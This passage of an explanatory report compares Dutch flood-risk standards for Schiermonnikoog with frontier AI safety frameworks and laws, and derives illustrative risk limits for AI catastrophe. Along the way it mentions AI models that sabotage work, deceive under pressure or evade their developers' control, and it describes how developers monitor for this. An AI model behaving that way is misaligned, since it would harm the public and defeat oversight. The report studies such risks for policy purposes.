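The rest must come mainly from a lower estimate of mortality. With no evacuation, a limit of 1 in 1,000 fits a mortality of 1 percent. With 50 to 60 percent evacuated, a limit of 1 in 100 fits a mortality of 0.2 to 0.25 percent. The minister wrote that new simulations show less serious floods than the analysts had assumed. Much of the village would stay dry even in conditions expected once in 2,000 years. A flood would probably cause tens of millions of euros in damage and a few deaths, compared with many billions of euros and hundreds of deaths in the river area.

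This calculation treats the legal figures as exact, although they are rounded to classes about a factor of three apart. Schiermonnikoog would move two classes, from 1 in 1,000 past 1 in 300 to 1 in 100, so its calculated requirement must have changed by at least the width of the 1-in-300 class, a factor of about 3. Evacuation of 50 to 60 percent cannot explain even this minimum change. In June 2026 the minister cited a national risk study with a higher expected share, 65 percent for the Frisian islands (all those in the table except Texel). That gives a factor of 2.9, which is still slightly too small.

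The argument about evacuation therefore affects the outcome less than the public dispute suggests. If nobody could evacuate and mortality were 0.2 to 0.25 percent, the individual limit would require a flood probability of 1 in 200 to 1 in 250, and the nearest legal class is 1 in 300. Even if the islanders were entirely right about evacuation, they would not get the present 1 in 1,000 back unless the flood simulations were also wrong.

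### The objections and the minister's reply

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "evacuation". According to Persbureau Ameland's *Schiermonnikoog vindt luisterend oor bij Deltacommissaris* (2026), evacuating the islands, in the sense of getting people off them, is almost impossible, and people can only shelter there temporarily. In the calculation, though, people count as evacuated if they reach a safe place outside the area that could flood, such as higher ground on the same island, before the water comes. People who go upstairs in a flooded house do not count, although many would survive, so the minister considers the calculation cautious.

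The islanders also worry about the days after a flood, when they would depend on boats for supplies and might run short of fresh water. The calculation does not deal with this well, because it bases mortality on the depth and speed of the water. The minister says emergency plans should cover that period, and the state has offered to help the islands improve theirs. It is reasonable to leave this to emergency plans, but they still needed work when the minister proposed the new limits.

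Parliament objected to that order. On 2 February 2026, Vellinga-Beemsterboer, Boelsma-Hoekstra and Bromet (2026) proposed a motion, *Motie van het lid Vellinga-Beemsterboer c.s*, asking the government to postpone the revision until it had consulted the local authorities thoroughly and the safety strategy was clearer. They argued that the proposal took too little account of the long evacuation time and the effects of salt water. Parliament adopted an amended version of the motion. In April, a second motion by Vellinga-Beemsterboer, Boelsma-Hoekstra and colleagues (2026), also titled *Motie van het lid Vellinga-Beemsterboer c.s*, asked the government not to let the project on Schiermonnikoog stall while the standard was undecided. The project, called 1EILAUN, combines the reinforcement with other local plans, and the municipality had to apply for funding for those plans before the summer.

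The water boards accept the method behind the standards, but they wanted their administrators involved earlier and worry that the method is hard to explain. The island authorities also accept it but want an exception because they consider an island fundamentally different from the mainland. The minister refused, on the grounds that the method already takes local circumstances into account and that money spent on a dike that is safe enough would not be available for dikes that still need strengthening.

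The minister denied that the proposal had a financial motive, but also wrote that the country could not afford unnecessary reinforcement because of the enormous shortages. Both statements can be true if the new limits follow from the method and the shortages are only the reason for refusing an exception. The timing supports the denial, since the government agreed to the twelve-year review, including a new look at evacuation, before the standards took effect.

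The minister's other defence, that independent experts set the standards without politics, is less convincing. In 2017 administrators made some standards stricter than the calculations required, so an exception for the islands would not be the first. The evacuation share is also partly a choice about how cautious to be. Assuming that nobody escapes is unrealistic, as the minister argued, but it gave the islanders a safety margin they are now losing. Van Dantzig pointed out in 1956 that such choices can hide a political decision.

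### The position in 2026

On 3 June 2026 the minister met the province of Fryslân, the municipality of Schiermonnikoog and the regional water board. They agreed to leave the technical calculation to experts and to work out a safety strategy for each island, starting with Schiermonnikoog. The state will pay for an independent adviser to guide the process. The work will run alongside the legal change, not before it, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), dated 19 June.

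By the end of 2026, the parties want to know which measures the strategies require, what these will cost and how that compares with reinforcing the dike. The minister promised to take relevant results into account in the decision on the standards. The minister considered the February motion carried out, although it had asked the government to wait for more clarity. The final decision is still open. Schiermonnikoog will need a smaller reinforcement even under the new limit, and the region may still combine other works with it if it can fund them.

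The minister had also promised to take no irreversible steps before parliament's committee debate on water. That debate took place on 25 June, as 1848.nl's *Moties en toezeggingen naar aanleiding van het commissiedebat Water* (2026) records, so the promise no longer delays the legal change.

The new limits require an amendment to the government decree. The regional authorities and the public can comment on a draft, the Council of State advises, and both houses of parliament see the text before the government adopts it. In April the minister expected this to take about a year and a half. On that schedule the new limits cannot take effect before autumn 2027, and until then the legal maximum on Schiermonnikoog remains 1 in 1,000.

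## What frontier AI rules use in place of a risk limit

Dutch law sets a maximum flood probability, and engineers use it to derive design requirements down to the slope of a single dike. As of late 2026, the main laws and company policies for frontier AI attach duties to specified dangerous abilities, amounts of computing power and sizes of disaster. None of them limits the yearly probability of a disaster, and most leave the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

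### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which a developer must take extra precautions. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) classifies thresholds by what they measure.

A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and outsiders can check it fairly easily. But the number is a poor guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation.

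A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stated safeguards become mandatory or work must stop. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Testers can look for this ability before release.

A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable risk in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. The Dutch flood standards are risk thresholds. A hypothetical threshold for AI might limit a developer's models to a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an incident with over 1,000 deaths. To apply it, someone would have to estimate how many people will try to misuse the models, how often the safeguards will fail and how much damage will follow.

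Capability thresholds resemble the Dutch standards from before 2017 more than the current ones. The old standards covered how high the water might rise but not the other ways a dike could fail. Similarly, the harm a model does depends on its safeguards as well as its capabilities, so a very capable model with good safeguards may do far less harm than a less capable one with bad safeguards. Unlike capability thresholds, the old Dutch standards did attach a probability to the water level.

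### Anthropic: strong arguments instead of a number

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, the 2023 version specified the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

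A rewrite in February 2026 changed this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the world could become less safe. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

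| Capability or use | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the few experts who can develop new weapons of this kind | Extend the same protections to more uses and warn policymakers about the most worrying routes | The same, including for well-funded groups |
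| Working with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | The systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, test the models' alignment and pursue ambitious security research | Neither users, states, insiders nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

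The right-hand column comes closest to a limit on risk, but "significantly more likely" doesn't specify a baseline or how large an increase counts as significant. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack without AI were 1 in 1,000, and AI raised it to 1.1 in 1,000. One reviewer might call that increase insignificant, while another might object that it adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the policy's benchmark for new weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that people may differ greatly on what counts as a good risk assessment.

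The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other developers are creating anyway.

Anthropic publishes its assessments in Risk Reports every three to six months. Its website says these reports "quantify risk", but the headings in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rate it in words, such as "low" and "very unlikely". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that the argument on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) splits each risk into three factors: the probability that something goes wrong, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

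The Dutch formula for individual risk has the same structure, but analysts put a number on each factor. Ratings such as "very unlikely" and "low" can't be multiplied, so the final AI risk rating is a judgement about the whole argument. In August Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers can tell that the company has become more worried, but not whether "low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

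The same article describes a failure that a numerical estimate would have had to include. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models. Dutch flood probabilities, for example, include the chance that a barrier fails to close. A verbal rating can also allow for such failures, but it does not show how much weight they were given.

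### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes numbers. A developer reaches it if its models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A developer also reaches it if AI capabilities improve, or are expected to improve, at twice the previous rate, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup. In the policy's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, so a year's progress is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double the rate, a year brings two years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

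These numbers measure the speed of research, not the chance of harm. Anthropic chose to measure speed because fast progress could make all the other dangers arrive close together, leaving less time to prepare for them.

Even so, specialists with access to the data disagreed on whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, saw a fuller, private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards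 "not yet". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's wider investigation that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. Zinner explains that the policy allows for expectations because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time that progress shows up in test results. The Dutch alert value similarly gives early warning. But Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts from the public, so outsiders cannot check its judgement as they could a dike's calculated flood probability.

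Meeting the threshold has some fixed consequences. For example, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model if the public version leaves out important information. The policy requires a delay only in limited cases, such as when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The company can always pause voluntarily, and on 30 November it suspended the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

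### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A "High" model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development. An internal group of safety experts advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership decides.

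The framework thus defines severe harm in numbers, but it only requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimise" the risk of that harm. The Dutch system instead sets a legal flood probability.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the upper threshold, "Critical", for cyberattacks. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This ability calls for stronger safeguards, but OpenAI did not have to show in the announcement that the probability of a damaging attack was below any particular figure.

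Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was already preparing a new framework and that monitoring Astra added about 20 percent to its computing costs. That autumn, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI regards this as a distant goal, since new abilities emerge in ways that make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant. Even with a safety case, OpenAI would still have to choose how safe is safe enough, a level that a regulator may set in other industries.

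Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, sets them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Google tests its models for early signs of these capabilities and sets alert thresholds below the critical levels so that it has time to respond. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, although Google judged that it had not reached the critical level. If a model reaches a critical level, Google releases it only after an internal governance body approves a safety case.

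Several of Google's levels refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Like the expected loss in van Dantzig's formula, this combines a probability with a size. The phrase therefore has the form of a risk threshold, but Google gives no figure for the probability or the size. Its staff have to judge whether a capability would add enough harm to matter, and outsiders cannot tell from the published levels how much harm that is.

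### What xAI's percentages measure

xAI, which makes the Grok models and now belongs to SpaceX, has gone further in setting numerical limits. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 contains two numerical "risk acceptance criteria". A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. It must also be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a test called MASK, which establishes what a model treats as true through neutral questions, then measures how often the model contradicts this under pressure to say something else.

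These are clear limits that an outsider with access to the model and the questions could check. Grok 4, with a reported dishonesty rate of 43 percent, met the second one. But they limit how a model responds to test questions and do not directly limit harm in the world. Suppose a model answers exactly 1 in 20 restricted questions, and each rewording of a question has the same independent chance of getting an answer. Someone who tries 20 wordings then has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one answer. Whether that answer leads to any deaths depends on what it contains, what the person could have found elsewhere and whether they can build a weapon.

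The result also depends on the choice of questions. Adding questions that the model easily recognises as dangerous would lower the answer rate without making the model safer.

Dutch engineers also check stand-ins, such as the safety factor for a slope, but they derive these from the legal flood probability. xAI's framework contains no similar derivation for 1 in 20 or 1 in 2. Each may be a sensible requirement, but nobody can say what level of risk it corresponds to. The same is true of the factor of 2 in Anthropic's threshold for AI research.

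### What governments ask for

The most direct public request for a risk limit is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they chose them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate.

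A footnote to the commitments lets companies define the thresholds through capabilities, safeguards, the way a model is deployed or estimates of risk, so a framework can comply without giving probabilities. Anthropic's current policy is harder to reconcile with the promise to stop. It still commits the company to assess absolute risk, but the decision to go ahead can depend partly on the benefits and on what competitors are doing, and the commitments make no exception for either.

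The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. That chapter requires each company to adopt "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. For four kinds of risk, the criteria must be measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The four are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. Companies must also leave a safety margin for errors in their assessments.

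The Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They can give numerical ranges or descriptions, such as "unlikely" with a "high" impact. Developers choose the criteria and have to justify them to the EU's AI Office, which can question the choice. The Office therefore has some influence over the level of risk, but no common figure to judge it against.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's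 or user's control. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify models capable of such harm.

The legislature chose a number of victims (the N in an FN curve) but no yearly probability (the F). The definition determines which risks a developer has to address in its framework. A developer that finds a material chance of 60 deaths can still release the model under this law if it follows its own published rules.

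New York came closer to setting a limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Courts and officials would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's definition and drops the ban. GovAI notes that company frameworks helped shape all these laws, which may explain why the laws have developers set their own thresholds.

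### What experts think of thresholds

In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to a survey on what they would want from thresholds, and 166 (44 percent) took part. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). All questions were optional, and only about 115 people answered the last ones.

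| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| A company should examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
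| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents disagreed most strongly with the arrangement that largely exists today. They also did not want governments alone to decide, and preferred panels of different stakeholders.

Respondents were much less sure that thresholds should be quantitative, or at least expressed as ranges of numbers. On this statement, 32 percent neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement, and it had the least support of the eight qualities listed. Respondents gave a single risk threshold a low score but favoured separate ones for different harms, so they did not reject risk thresholds altogether. Among ways to justify a risk threshold, cost-benefit analysis had the most support, ahead of expert opinion, comparison with other industries and public preferences.

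Private-sector respondents were less supportive of deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, averaging −0.08 compared with 0.70 for everyone else. The published averages are consistent with groups of 12 and 33 people, so this comparison probably covers only a small part of the sample. The survey also had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues warn that its wording may have suggested that they were.

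### Why developers prefer capability thresholds

The usual reason for preferring capability thresholds is that developers can test a model's abilities directly. OpenAI includes a danger in its framework only if evaluations exist, or are feasible, that closely track the potential for severe harm. Anthropic applies its automated research threshold to AI but not yet to energy or robotics, partly because progress in AI is easier to assess. The probability of harm also depends on other people's intentions and on the defences of hospitals, laboratories and power companies, which a developer cannot test or control.

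Anthropic gives two further reasons for avoiding fixed requirements. It says the technology changes too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become too dangerous, and that it cannot keep the total risk low by itself while others build similar models. The second reason counts against one company promising to keep total risk below a limit, but not against a public limit that applies to every company. In its policy, Anthropic concludes that third parties would best govern the industry as a whole.

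The argument from measurement has weakened as models have improved. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". In the same survey, respondents named the limitations of model evaluations and the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk among the main obstacles to capability thresholds.

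Capability thresholds are also easy to revise. Anthropic reworded its thresholds for AI research and new biological weapons in spring 2026. The new wording may well be better, since the old text on AI research was ambiguous. Still, Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. The Dutch government is also relaxing some of its standards, but only through a public procedure that involves parliament. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

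## How an acceptable level of AI risk could be chosen

A company that sets a capability threshold must have some idea of how much risk is too much, but most companies do not express it as a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that they try. In one of its examples, an AI system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage, but the paper leaves both figures in the example unspecified.

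This example limits the risk that a system adds, while a Dutch flood standard limits the total risk. A limit on added risk needs a baseline, which can change over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1 percent without AI and that each new model may add half a percentage point. If the baseline for each model includes the risk that earlier models added, four models in a row can comply while the yearly chance triples to 3 percent.

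Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds address the harm itself. But nobody can yet estimate the risk from AI reliably, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company would first define the risk it finds acceptable, then use that to help set its capability thresholds, and then decide about particular models mainly by testing their capabilities.

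A company might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its models contribute to an attack with 1,000 deaths. If its analysts conclude that a model able to guide a beginner through every step of making a weapon would exceed this limit, that ability becomes a capability threshold. Dutch engineers similarly convert a flood probability into a safety factor for a slope, but unlike the company's analysts, they can calculate the conversion.

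A risk estimate that is too unreliable for deciding on a release can still help set a capability threshold, because a company can set thresholds long before a release, when there is time for outside criticism and less commercial pressure to reach a convenient answer. If the estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a more direct role. Dutch flood law made a comparable change in 2017, once specialists understood well enough how dikes fail.

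### Numbers proposed for AI

Most published figures for AI concern only the size of a disaster. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies on how well they define the risk they are willing to tolerate, and almost all scored below 10 percent. None of the companies combined severity with probability. xAI gives a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but no probability.

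A draft US bill from Anthropic also sets no probability threshold. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), the government could block a model only if at least 50 people were at risk of imminent serious harm or death, or if the model might cause at least $1 billion in property damage. "At risk" could describe a one-in-two chance or a one-in-a-million chance, so somebody would still have to decide how high the chance must be.

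In testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the human race would accept an extinction risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year, as PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports. Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, used the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards as his benchmark. In a 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he argued that if a 1 in 10 million chance per year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the figure for extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

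Russell concluded that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That factor fits a present risk of 0.1 percent per year, or about a 10 percent chance spread evenly over a century. The interview quotes estimates of 10 to 25 percent from heads of AI companies, but doesn't give the period they cover. If the 10 percent applied to the next ten years, the factor would be ten times larger.

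The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept far more risk. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) reports that he puts his "Faust parameter", his term for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development, at 2 percent. Spread over a century, that total comes to about 1 in 5,000 per year, or 20,000 times Russell's limit.

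Häggström, a mathematician, gives no number of his own but warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or just under one half. A useful limit therefore has to cover all models together over a fixed period, just as the Dutch limits cover all the ways a dike can fail in a year.

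### Levels in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in other industries have used numerical limits for decades. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) compares nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level by weighing a technology's advantages against its possible harm. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects the levels used in a wider range of fields. The table draws on both papers, and on Koessler and colleagues for the British figures.

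| Event | Highest accepted chance |
|---|---|
| Failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely, US | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| Damage to a reactor core, US | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| Damage to a reactor core, France | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
| Large release of radioactivity, France and Russia | 1 in 10 million per reactor per year |
| Death from a nuclear accident for a person outside the site, UK | 1 in 10,000 per year as a limit, 1 in a million as an objective |
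| Harm from a rocket launch to the most endangered member of the public, US | 1 in a million per launch |

Behrens and Özcan give the US level for a large release as 1 in a million, while Zamalloa-Chion gives it as 1 in 100,000. By either figure, Russell's starting point of 1 in 10 million for a meltdown is much stricter than what regulators require. It matches the French and Russian level for a large release, which is rarer and worse than core damage.

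His next step is lenient by comparison. He makes the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, although extinction would kill 820,000 times as many people even if a meltdown killed 10,000.

The unit in which a risk limit is set matters as much as the number. At the American limit, core damage would occur about once every 23 years across the world's roughly 440 reactors. Aviation's limit of one disaster per billion hours would be unsuitable for AI if copied directly. If a billion people each used a model for an hour a day, their use would total 365 billion hours a year, and the limit would permit 365 disasters a year.

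British nuclear regulation relies less on fixed numbers. Operators must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. The Dutch nuclear rule is closer to an FN criterion. It limits the chance of an accident with at least 10 deaths to 1 in 100,000 per year, and the limit falls with the square of the number of deaths. For accidents with at least N deaths, the limit is therefore 0.001/N² per year, the same as in the Dutch guideline for chemical plants.

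The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises an expert meeting during the AI Action Summit, where participants disagreed about whether such levels can guide AI policy. Some pointed out that frontier AI is new, changes constantly and has so many uses that its risks are hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. The Dutch experience partly supports this reply. The Delta Commission chose its number long before anyone could calculate the chance that a dike would fail, but it did have 65 years of tide records.

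The Dutch flood standards seem to have played little part in this debate. Zamalloa-Chion includes them in a list of safety levels meant to show how far people's tolerance for AI extinction risk departs from ordinary practice. The list includes the Dutch target for disasters with many deaths, but Zamalloa-Chion does not use it to calculate a limit for AI.

### The three Dutch criteria applied to extinction

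The calculation below illustrates what the Dutch criteria would imply for an AI catastrophe that killed all 8.2 billion people. It is not an estimate of the actual risk or a proposed standard.

The limit on individual risk is the simplest to apply. Everyone dies and nobody can evacuate, so mortality is 1 and the evacuation fraction is 0:

0.00001 / (1 × 1) = 1 in 100,000 per year

Van Dantzig's economic optimum amounts to the yearly cost of making a flood e times (about 2.7 times) less likely, divided by the damage. AI safeguards have no height, but a regulator could enter that yearly cost directly. Suppose that it is 1 billion euros, and that each death counts as 6.7 million euros, the value in Kind's totals for Dutch floods. Then

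damage = 8.2 billion × 6.7 million ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁶ euros

optimum = 10⁹ / (5.5 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁸

or about 2 in 100 million per year. The FN rule for Dutch chemical plants gives

0.001 / (8.2 × 10⁹)² ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²³

The same calculations for a catastrophe that kills 1 percent of humanity, or 82 million people, complete the table.

| Criterion | Everyone dies | 1 percent die |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 1,000 per year |
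| Economic optimum | 1 in 55 million per year | 1 in 550,000 per year |
| Quadratic FN rule | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ per year | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ per year |

For Dutch dikes, the individual limit and the economic optimum often lead to similar standards. Here they differ by a factor of 550, and the FN rule is stricter than the individual limit by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. The individual limit ignores the number of victims, while the economic optimum tightens in proportion to that number and the FN rule in proportion to its square. The gaps are therefore much larger for 8.2 billion possible victims than for the few thousand in a polder.

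An extinction risk exactly at the individual limit amounts to 82,000 expected deaths a year, a total the limit was never meant to control. This weakness is more obvious for the smaller catastrophe. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 means an almost 10 percent chance per century that 82 million people die, about as many as in the Second World War. The calculation also assumes that everybody is equally likely to be a victim. If all 82 million lived in one country and nobody there survived, the limit on the yearly chance of that catastrophe would again be 1 in 100,000. Dutch analysts make the same kind of correction when they look at the most endangered neighbourhood instead of the average one.

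At the economic optimum, about 150 deaths a year are expected. At 6.7 million euros per death, that is a loss of 1 billion euros a year, which equals the yearly cost of cutting the risk by another factor of e. The optimum depends directly on this cost, which is invented. If the cost were 100 billion euros a year, the optimum would be about 2 in a million. The optimum would be more lenient than the individual limit only if the cost were above 550 billion euros a year.

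The optimum also assumes that every further cut costs the same. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 55 million would take about 11 cuts, at a total cost of about 11 billion euros a year. Tide records give some reason to expect a constant cost per cut for dikes, but there is no comparable evidence for AI. Some early safeguards may be cheap, but beyond a certain point more spending might not reduce the risk further without a new idea or a halt to development.

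The damage figure of 5.5 × 10¹⁶ euros serves as a weight for very small probabilities. Nobody could pay that amount, which is about 550 times what the world produces in a year. It comes from what Dutch households would pay for a small reduction in their own risk, applied to every person on Earth. At the optimum, the expected loss is only 12 cents per person per year. Whether a Dutch value should apply everywhere is a harder question. If the value per life were five times lower, in line with lower average incomes, the acceptable probability would be five times higher. Many people would reject a calculation that makes safety less valuable where people are poor.

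The FN rule is the least usable of the three at this scale. It permits extinction once in 7 × 10²² years, about 5 trillion times the age of the universe. Even the risk from asteroids, if it is near Russell's 1 in 100 million per year, is hundreds of trillions of times too high. The rule was a guideline for single plants, and its designers had no accident near this size in mind. The line that Dutch analysts used to check floods nationally, about 1,100/N², would permit a yearly extinction risk of roughly 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The two official Dutch lines therefore give limits that differ by a factor of about a million, and neither limit could guide a decision, because both would in effect ban any activity with a conceivable path to extinction. Häggström doubts that even crossing a street would pass a strict enough limit of this kind, because a chance encounter can set off a chain of events that ends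 in a world war.

A regulator following the Dutch method would take the stricter of the individual limit and the economic optimum, which here is about 2 in 100 million, and then consider societal risk separately. That number is close to Russell's figure only by coincidence, because it depends on an invented cost of 1 billion euros.

### Losses with no recovery

Van Dantzig's model assumes that people repair the dikes within a year of a flood and that the risk then returns to what it was before. His fund could pay for one flood after another. After extinction, nobody would be left to repair anything or receive compensation.

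Extinction can happen only once, but this barely changes the arithmetic. The expected loss is p · V / r for a repeatable disaster and p · V / (r + p) for one that can happen only once, and the two are practically equal when p is 2 in 100 million and r is a few percent. Choosing V is harder. The economic calculation above makes killing everyone exactly 100 times as bad as killing 1 percent of humanity. It is arguably much worse than that, because after the smaller disaster the other 99 percent could rebuild. Van Dantzig also expected losses to jump where recovery became impossible.

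The FN rule does treat extinction as worse than that, by a factor of 10,000, but this factor comes from an aversion to industrial disasters and has nothing to do with recovery. A better remedy is to multiply the damage by a factor the authorities choose, as van Dantzig proposed for human lives. With a factor of 10, the optimum for extinction would be 1 in 550 million per year. The method can accommodate the objection this way, but it doesn't determine which factor is right.

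An irreversible loss also removes the chance to learn from failure, as the Dutch did after 1953. Regulators could not tighten a limit on extinction risk after an extinction, which is a reason to set a stricter limit than the best estimates suggest.
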